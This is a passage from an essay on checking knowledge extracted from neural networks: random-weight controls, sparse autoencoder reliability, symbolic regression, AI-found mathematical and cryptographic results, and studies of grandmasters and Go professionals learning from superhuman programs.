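The same control has raised doubts about sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature and then used the description to judge which words activated it. The descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes.

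To check that the scores could fall at all, the researchers also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores dropped nearly to chance. This suggests that the main result occurred because a random network still receives a consistent input for each word, and much of the structure in those inputs survives random calculations. For example, one feature in an untrained model responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". These are real patterns in the text that the model could pass along without learning anything.

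The features of random and trained models did differ in ways that the score didn't capture. In random models, most features responded to one word or a handful. In later layers of trained models, more of them responded to a variety of words with related meanings. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't show whether sparse autoencoders have found anything in a trained model. They don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing.

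An untrained control also gives a better starting point for measuring a result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests repeating the analysis on $B$ random networks and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Researchers tried this on BERT with probes that judged from its activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT, probably because a random network still passes on information about which words are in the review. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the gap between it and the random versions widened in later layers, and a more sensitive test might have detected it.

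The choice of what to randomise matters too. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activity. The model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before any further processing, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. The control kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything after them, and it still scored about 38% at the last layer. The trained layers did only modestly better. But the embeddings are themselves a product of training, so the control's score doesn't show that most of the result was an artefact. Comparison with this control measures only what the later layers added, and excludes everything the model had learned about geography in its embeddings.

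Failing an untrained control doesn't always rule out a discovery, because a pattern that also appears with random weights may be a true fact about the data. But the pattern can't be attributed to training, and a simpler analysis of the data could have found it. Passing the control shows that training changed what the method found, but not that the model uses the pattern or that the method has described it correctly.

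### Running the extraction again

Another check is to repeat the extraction with changes that shouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only their random starting values. With about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, runs shared only 30% of them. Some designs were more stable than others, but features differed between runs in three language models.

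They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. This matters a great deal if a feature looks like a new scientific concept. Researchers should at least check whether it reappears when they rerun the autoencoder before asking a biologist to spend a year on it.

A feature that appears in only one run may still be real, though. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activity by adding together about 20 patterns at a time from a known list of 3,200. When some patterns were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity. But three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the patterns, and the best recovered 43%. They found the most common patterns and missed nearly all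 the rare ones. Repeated runs could therefore all find the same common patterns and miss rare ones, where a discovery is more likely to be.

Repetition also can't expose a bias that every run shares. Guided backpropagation would give almost the same map every time, because it barely depends on the network. An observer who always divides the wheel into two regions will always find a context-free language. Blair and Pollack learned much more by changing the resolution, the setting Kolen had blamed, than they would have by changing only the random starting numbers.

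### Looking for rival explanations

Even a stable result may be one of many that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough to search almost exhaustively.

XOR has several natural descriptions, including "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the second is 1 and the first isn't". These give the same answers but involve different intermediate steps, so it seems reasonable to ask which one the network uses.

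The researchers found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its units as logical steps such as "and" and "or". That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network with two inputs, most of them incompatible with each other.

They also started with two possible algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow these to one.

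Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations based on circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging because language models perform many tasks. XOR is also unusually easy to match because it has only four possible inputs. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

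If several explanations of a network agree in every case and all let people predict and control it, perhaps it doesn't matter that there is more than one. People can use whichever is most convenient, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which give identical predictions. But explanations that agree on familiar cases may disagree on new ones, as Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks did with the originals. Researchers should therefore try to build the best rival explanation they can and find a case where its prediction differs.

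This check can only eliminate rival explanations that someone has thought of, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. If the true explanation depends on a concept that people don't have, it won't be among the candidates, and researchers may accept the best of the familiar ones instead.

### Changing the supposed cause

Interventions can distinguish between explanations that observation can't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units called A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who removes B finds that the output is still right, and might report that A is the mechanism. Removing A instead would support the same claim about B. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B both pass the usual test perfectly. They are also equally simple, and swapping the two units changes nothing, so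 preferring the simpler explanation can't settle which one to report.

If we now set the input to 0 but force A to be 1, the network outputs 1. An explanation that involves only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B instead of A to be 1 rules out the explanation that involves only A in the same way, which leaves only the explanation with both units. We already knew which units to change in this example, but finding the right intervention is most of the work in a large model, where backup routes may operate only in certain contexts.

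Interventions can mislead too. To test whether a network follows some algorithm, researchers map patterns of its activity to the algorithm's intermediate values, then alter the activity and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm will match any network perfectly if there is no limit on how complex the mapping can be. In experiments, such mappings scored almost perfectly on networks with random weights, and they kept working on new test data.

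A complicated enough mapping can make a network appear to contain structure that was supplied by the mapping itself, just as a complicated enough codebook can turn any text into any message. Allowing only simple mappings, such as weighted sums, limits this risk, but they will miss anything the network stores in a more complicated form. Researchers therefore have to decide how much complexity to allow, and they should run the same intervention on an untrained network to see how much of the success comes from the mapping.

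Korznikov and colleagues found a related problem with sparse autoencoders. They tested whether changing an autoencoder's features could make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. A normally trained autoencoder scored 0.72, and one whose feature patterns had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.73. The constrained autoencoder scored 0.87 for how easily its features could be described, close to the normal one's 0.90.

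The requirement that patterns stay "close to random" was loose, however. Each pattern needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A pattern could meet this requirement and still learn enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 to some real feature, far more than chance would produce among patterns of over 2,000 numbers. When the researchers froze the patterns at their starting values, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Training therefore contributes something, and the researchers say their results aren't a case against sparse autoencoders. But the frozen random patterns still scored high enough that a successful edit, by itself, is weak evidence that a feature matches a concept the model uses.

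A perfect account of how the email network came to accept "25.net" could pass all these checks and would still be wrong about email addresses.

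## Checking that an extracted finding is new and true

A description can be faithful to the network and still be false about the world, so researchers have to test its claims separately. A true claim may already be known, or a simpler analysis might have found it, as happened with the finding about DNA twist from the 1993 promoter rules.

The usual checks, roughly in order of cost, are to:

1. Search the literature for the claim, including under other names.
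2. Test it on held-out data, which neither the model nor the people extracting the claim have used.
3. Write down a prediction before the results are in, ideally one that contradicts the accepted view.
4. Run an experiment that changes the supposed cause, and see whether the effect follows.

Only the literature search checks whether a finding is new. Held-out data can show that a pattern wasn't a fluke of the original sample, but analysts who keep reusing the same held-out data can end up fitting their claim to it. Writing down a prediction before looking at the data prevents this. Even a correct prediction can't distinguish a cause from a correlate, though, and doing so usually takes an experiment.

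A literature search can show that a finding is old, but not that it's new. The mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 turned out to be in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). It's easy to mistake a language model's answer for a new finding, because the earlier paper may have been in the model's training data. Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model derived the result or reproduced it.

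A new result can come from an existing method. In 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that OpenAI then corrected the announcement to acknowledge Spanish researchers, and its headline includes the claim "the method is ours". Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) identifies the researchers as Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the problem for years, and his former student Luis Martínez Zoroa.

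Researchers also need to check whether the model was necessary to reach the finding. They can compare their result with a no-access baseline, which is the score reached by an explainer who sees the same task and data but not the model. If that explainer reaches the same finding, the finding may still be valuable, but it isn't evidence that the extraction worked.

### Gravity from orbital data

Symbolic regression extracts a formula from a network by searching for a short one that matches the network's outputs. The search typically starts with random formulas, then repeatedly alters and combines the best ones, penalising length.

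The number of candidate formulas grows quickly with the number of operations. In Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Written as $(m_1 \times m_2) \div (r \times r)$, this expression uses three operations. With three quantities and the four basic operations of arithmetic, there are about 26,000 formulas with three operations and about 1.2 billion with six, although many are equivalent.

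*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a way to make the search manageable. The researchers built a network whose points stood for the Sun, planets and large moons, and whose links stood for possible forces between them. They trained it on 30 years of observed movements, then applied symbolic regression only to the part that computed the forces. This produced a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation.

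Physicists had known the answer for over three centuries, so it was easy to confirm. But the researchers also relied heavily on prior knowledge to find it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that the network's design explicitly imposed Newton's laws of motion. The network therefore had to express what it learned as forces, which left only the formula for the force to find. If the law were unknown, researchers wouldn't know what to build into the network.

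Vafa and colleagues tried a network without this help. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the coordinates of each sun and its planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and ran symbolic regression on those predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law for every sample, so symbolic regression didn't cause the failure.

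The comparison is a little unfair, though. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another and were much lighter than their suns, so a planet's mass hardly affected its path. The transformer was given only the paths, and the masses would have been hard to work out from them. But that can't explain why some of the formulas left out distance, which the paths do show.

A model can also predict these orbits without using forces, because each planet keeps following the same ellipse. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on why the transformer failed, distinguishes Johannes Kepler's geometric description of orbits from Newton's explanation of them, and treats only Newton's explanation as a model of the underlying mechanism. Kepler's description is still true and useful, so a transformer that had learned it would contain knowledge, though not the kind the researchers were looking for.

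Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with the board game Othello. They randomly assigned each board position a 0 or 1, taught a model some of these answers, and tested whether it gave the same answer when different sequences of moves led to the same board. A transformer first trained on 20 million games scored 0.703, and one without that training scored 0.708. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes that left the list of legal moves unchanged, so the models had kept enough of the board to predict moves but not necessarily all of it.

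Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model contains a general law. Repeating symbolic regression on several samples is a useful check even when nobody knows the right answer, since a universal law should give the same formula each time. A formula that passes still needs to predict something new. Newton's law passed such a test in 1846, when astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of the position Urbain Le Verrier had calculated from unexplained movements of Uranus. He could not have calculated it from Kepler's ellipses alone.

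### Findings from biological models

Biologists often have no known law to check an extracted claim against. The Stowers Institute's *A clearer view of what AI learns from DNA* presents PISA, a method from the institute's Zeitlinger Lab for visualising what deep-learning models learn from DNA. PISA works at the level of single bases, the letters of the genetic sequence.

Biologists have to check each pattern that PISA reveals. A pattern that matches a known control sequence shows that the model has learned familiar biology. An unfamiliar pattern might be a discovery or an artifact of the laboratory procedure. For example, enzymes used to prepare DNA cut some sequences more readily than others, and a model can learn this preference from the data. A detailed and faithful picture of the model would include both the biology and the artifacts. To find out whether a cell uses a particular base,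 biologists can change the base and measure what happens.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* makes a more specific claim. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on such fragments and other human DNA. Prima Mente then used Pleiades and blood samples from 81 people, about half of them diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, to build a classifier that detects the disease.

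Goodfire expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier research had linked to the disease. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into features and traced which ones affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated closely with the length of the DNA fragments.

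The next step was to build a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone. Goodfire took seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It resampled the training data 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that it selected in at least 90 of those samples. It then tested the result on 25 people from another study, along with classifiers built from other information:

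| Information used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen person without the disease, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It measures accuracy, not fidelity to Pleiades. Fragment length probably did better than guessing, but with only 25 people, we can't be confident that it works better than methylation.

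The final classifier scored 0.51 on people with and without Parkinson's disease. Goodfire suggests the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. That would be useful for diagnosis, but a classifier that didn't work on new data would also score about 0.5.

Researchers already used fragment length to detect cancer, and Goodfire drew on their work when choosing its seven measures. The systematic use of fragment length for Alzheimer's seems to be new. Goodfire describes the model's contribution as helping to decide which hypothesis to test first, which is reasonable, since its own analysts had expected something else.

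A biologist who knew the cancer research might have tried fragment length even without looking inside Pleiades. A baseline without access to the model would help show how much the model added. Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the model would also be useful, because longer fragments are longer inputs, and input length may be easy to detect even in a network with random weights.

Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect either the disease or a confounder, meaning something else that differed between the groups. For example, the fragments might differ because a clinic had stored patients' blood for longer than other people's. Testing on a second group makes it less likely that the result comes from something peculiar to one clinic, but only an experiment could establish a biological mechanism. The result is better described as a promising hypothesis until the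 larger studies now under way report their results, although Goodfire's *Life Sciences* describes it as the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

### Results that people can check directly

Today's strongest models can write proofs and programs, which people can check without knowing how the model produced them. Earlier researchers working on rule extraction did not foresee this.

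A recent example is the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a line, plane or larger flat region through the origin that the operator maps into itself. In a complex space with two or more dimensions, but finitely many, every operator has an invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the same is true of every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, where lengths and angles are still defined. There, the subspace must also be closed, meaning it contains all its limit points.

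People had got the invariant subspace problem wrong before. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts how Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew their proof because of a gap. Per Enflo published another argument that the answer is yes in 2023.

In December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper in which its model Claude proved that the answer is no. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace by taking the limit of operators built from larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. The answer was new, but Claude had adapted part of the method from an OpenAI result on a weaker version of the problem, which it read nine days before finding the proof. OpenAI's construction kept its building blocks separate, while Claude joined copies of the same block with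 small changes.

The release included a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to trust Claude to accept the result. The theorem would still be true even if Claude's account of how it found the proof were completely confabulated.

However, a computer can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. Novaknown reports that about 38 of OpenAI's 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper, so even a flawless proof in one of those files would prove something else.

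*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows how to check that a finding is true. The auditors rebuilt Claude's proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers. They also expanded the definitions in the statement until it used only those in Lean's standard mathematical library, and confirmed that the statement described the Hilbert-space problem.

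This mattered for novelty as well as truth. Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in the 1980s for Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not be defined. If the formal statement had allowed any Banach space, the theorem would have been true but already known for about 40 years.

As a control, the auditors also removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false. Without that requirement, applying the operator repeatedly to any point other than the origin and taking every finite linear combination of the results always gives an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space. Claude's proof no longer worked, which is the correct result and shows that the proof depended on the requirement.

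It is even better if experts have fixed the statement in advance. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody yet understands why the proof works, but Lean's library already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

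A result can be easy to check even if it isn't a theorem. In 2000 the United States adopted cryptographic standards based on elliptic curves, whose parameters came from numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness.

According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the leading theory was that an NSA employee had made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a reward for the answer in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, describing the task as a "historical password cracking challenge". Nobody claimed the reward for three years.

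In October 2026 an internal version of Claude solved the problem in under half an hour. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the employee who posed the problem had not mentioned the joke theory. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. The generator produced sequences of 20 bytes, and a program tried each one until it found a valid curve.

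In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own program to check this. He started the generator from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, tested the sequences in order, and found that the 1,842nd was the published seed for the curve P-256.

A calculation rules out coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contained about 63 million seconds, and every published seed on Valsorda's list appeared within the first 7,026 sequences from its starting time. That allows at most about $4 \times 10^{11}$ seeds, out of $2^{160}$, or roughly $10^{48}$, possible values. A particular published seed therefore had about a 3 in $10^{37}$ chance of matching by luck, and Valsorda's list contains ten matches. The seeds had also been public for decades, so nobody could have altered them to fit the answer.

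The explanation is incomplete. The procedure found 21 valid seeds on Valsorda's list, but only ten appear in the standards, and he found no good reason why the others don't. This doesn't cast doubt on the matches, but a full history of the standards would need to explain the missing seeds.

The answer also weakened the original suspicion. Even if the NSA could have chosen any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weakness that would have used 70 bits. Valsorda concludes that the finding rules out their method.

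### Knowledge that is harder to check

Results like these have a clear standard of success and are much easier to check than to find. The same is true of factoring a large number or writing a program that meets a precise specification. The claim about Alzheimer's is precise too, but checking it requires studying more patients, which computing can't replace.

A correct result also leaves out much of what the model used to find it. Valsorda's program confirms where the seeds came from, but it doesn't show why Claude considered a clock when people had been trying jokes. A proof doesn't record which ideas looked promising or how the model recognised a dead end. A mathematician who wants to learn to make those judgments is looking for latent knowledge, which they can't get from checking the proof alone.

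People can often check a perceptual model's answers but not how it reaches them. Suppose a model spots early cancers that radiologists miss. Biopsies can confirm individual cases, and a long record of successes would show that the model is good at the task, but radiologists still wouldn't know what to look for. Researchers would have to extract a description of the visual pattern, then test whether the description picks out the same cancers in new scans and whether the pattern reflects the disease or something about the scanner.

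A model's judgement is harder still to check, because there may be no test that settles whether it was right, as a biopsy can for a diagnosis. If a model recommends one research programme over another, the results may take ten years, a good outcome might be luck, and nobody will see what the rejected programme would have achieved. Experts could assess the model's stated reasons instead, but those reasons may be confabulated, and experts may favour the ones they already believe. A record of many similar decisions and their outcomes would help, as it does in weather forecasting, but the decisions for which people most want superhuman advice may be too rare to build one.

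## Checking that people have learned it

A finding can be new and true even if nobody understands it. The goal of extracting knowledge from a model is for people to learn it, and testing people is the only way to check that they have. In older work on rule extraction, researchers rarely ran such tests and usually called a set of rules comprehensible if it was small.

### Small rule sets and real readers

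In 2014 the computer scientist Alex Freitas described the drawbacks of using a model's size as the only measure of its comprehensibility. Counting rules and conditions ignores what they mean. A short rule may contradict what experts know, for example by predicting a lower risk for a patient as a known risk factor increases. Experts may also distrust a very small model because it looks too simple for the problem.

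A few researchers had tested readers directly. In 2011 Johan Huysmans and colleagues gave people classification models in the form of decision tables, decision trees, if-then rules, and rules based on weighted sums. People answered questions about the models significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently when they used the tables. TREPAN produces trees and the M-of-N algorithm produces rules, so neither uses the format that these readers handled best.

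In a survey the same year, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson found that people considered trees more understandable than rules, and complex models less understandable than simple ones. So size matters, but two descriptions of the same size can differ a lot in how well people can use them.

Even a perfect score on such a test may not show much learning. Someone can read an answer off a decision table without knowing why it is right. People who have learned from a model might perform better at the task, explain the idea, or extend it to problems the model never showed them. One ability doesn't guarantee the others. A chess player may find better moves without being able to explain them, and a student may repeat a correct explanation without being able to use it.

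### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

The best direct test of whether people can learn from a superhuman system used AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search through possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself, without using human games.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for ideas that chess players already had. They trained probes to read more than 100 human concepts from the network's activations, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw description of the board and on the untrained network, but improved rapidly on the network after about 32,000 of its million training steps, so it had learned something that made these concepts easier to read.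 When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from piece counts alone, the weights came close to the piece values that beginners learn.

This overlap should make teaching easier, because a new idea may combine concepts that players already know. But the probes' accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network. The researchers also used an automatic method to split the activations into recurring patterns, but most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

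Not all of AlphaZero's preferences are discoveries. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared the four networks' replies in a standard opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two strongly preferred another. Many human experts consider the two replies equally good. A player who studied only one of these networks could easily mistake its preference for a general principle of chess.

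### Searching for ideas that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, and compared the continuation AlphaZero chose in each with others it had searched and rejected.

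They assumed that a concept explained the preference and that a list of numbers, $v$, could represent it. To find $v$, they solved

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every move } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is one layer's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is the same for a rejected one. The concept should therefore be at least as strong throughout the preferred continuation. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in $v$, keeps most of them at zero. (Taken literally, a list of zeros meets these conditions, so a working program also needs to require a minimum gap.)

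The layer they mainly used has 16,384 activations, so many different lists could satisfy the conditions from one position. They therefore looked for "prototypes", other positions where the same $v$ separated good continuations from bad ones, and put each candidate concept through two filters.

The teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. This version agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes, which suggested that it didn't yet know the concept. The student trained on some of the prototypes and was tested on others. For comparison, another student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, but that doesn't mean people couldn't have learned them. Some may have been ideas the student already knew, or patterns that applied to only one position.

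To filter for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed $v$ better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The novelty filter is a sensible first check, but it measures what people have played, as represented by AlphaZero's network, rather than what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely arises in human games. The network also learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may represent positions like those in more detail than positions from human games. Running the same comparison on an untrained network would help show how much of the difference came from the positions themselves.

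### Testing four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then gave prototypes to four grandmasters as puzzles. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept before the teaching and four after it.

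In the first phase, the grandmasters chose a move in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but nobody named or explained the concepts. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change |
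|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

(The published change for the fourth grandmaster is 6 points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. If the 103 answers were independent, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2–3% of the time, but they aren't, because they come from just four people and 13 concepts. Nearly half of the overall gain came from the first grandmaster. The other three improved from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, which could well be chance.

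Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so the smallest standard error consistent with these counts and this average is about 0.32. The 95% confidence interval would then run from roughly 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. This still favours learning, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

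The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The researchers accept that seeing AlphaZero's answers may have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that players at this level are harder to prime because they already look for such moves. That is plausible, but a control group could have tested it. Kramnik had also worked on the 2022 study of AlphaZero, so at least one participant already knew the program's style.

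As in the experiment with computer students, some grandmasters could have studied random AlphaZero positions and then taken the same final test. This missing comparison matters because the computer student trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than the one trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. The prototypes may have been good chess lessons in general, as well as examples of a particular concept, and grandmasters could have benefited from them for the same reason.

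The scoring could also have hidden some learning. According to the earlier version of the study, grandmasters in the final phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. Their score measured how closely their choices matched AlphaZero's, just as fidelity measures how closely a readable model matches a network. It didn't measure how good their alternative moves were, or whether they won more games afterwards.

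### Finding the move and knowing why

The grandmasters' written comments give some evidence about whether they could explain what they had learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5. If Black chases the bishop away by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop goes back to e3. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed, so the detour helps White even though it seems to waste a move.

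AlphaZero's calculations included a continuation where White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at six. After the sacrifice, White is better if Black has a pawn on h6 but has a losing position if that pawn is missing. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained that the pawn on h6 would help White's attack. The grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's moves in four puzzles for this concept before the teaching, and found two in four new puzzles afterward.

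That is good evidence that the grandmaster could explain the move in this puzzle. Explaining the concept is harder, because the explanation has to cover the other puzzles too. In another puzzle, the key idea was to push a pawn from in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve White's pieces and limit Black's plans, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. Their description covers much of good chess, so it would hardly help a player decide when the concept applies.

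The researchers also compared the concept with ones people had already named, and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. These links give players a starting point, but they could also make an unfamiliar idea sound more familiar than it is. In this study, the method extracted lists of numbers and sets of examples, and the grandmasters had to work out the ideas.

A player can give a correct answer without fully understanding the concept behind it. Before the teaching, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move in a position where White was a pawn behind. This counted as correct, although the grandmaster had missed an important queen move later in the plan. In a new puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero gave more weight to the poor position of Black's rook. Schut and colleagues concluded that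 the grandmaster had probably not learned the concept.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players provide a much larger test, without any extracted concepts. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and superhuman Go programs became available the following year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to score each move:

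$$\text{quality} = 100\% - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the player's move})$$

For example, a player who gives up 2 percentage points of winning chances scores 98%. Average quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the new programs appeared. Players also began to leave familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game.

To study these departures, Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in their data. Before superhuman programs appeared, these novel moves scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. The gap later shrank to about 0.09 points, because novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60.

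Memorising the programs' exact moves can't fully explain the players' improvement. About 40% of all the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, and when the researchers removed those, the remaining moves had still improved. Players also improved at moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game was unlike any earlier one, and at replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendation. A player could still have memorised a general habit, such as taking a particular corner early, without understanding the reason for it.

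This study had no control group either, because all professionals lived through the same change, and other things could have changed at the same time. But the long flat period makes a coincidence less likely, and the improvement appears across far more people and games than in the AlphaZero experiment. Shin and colleagues say they haven't established that the programs made play more novel, or that novelty made it better.

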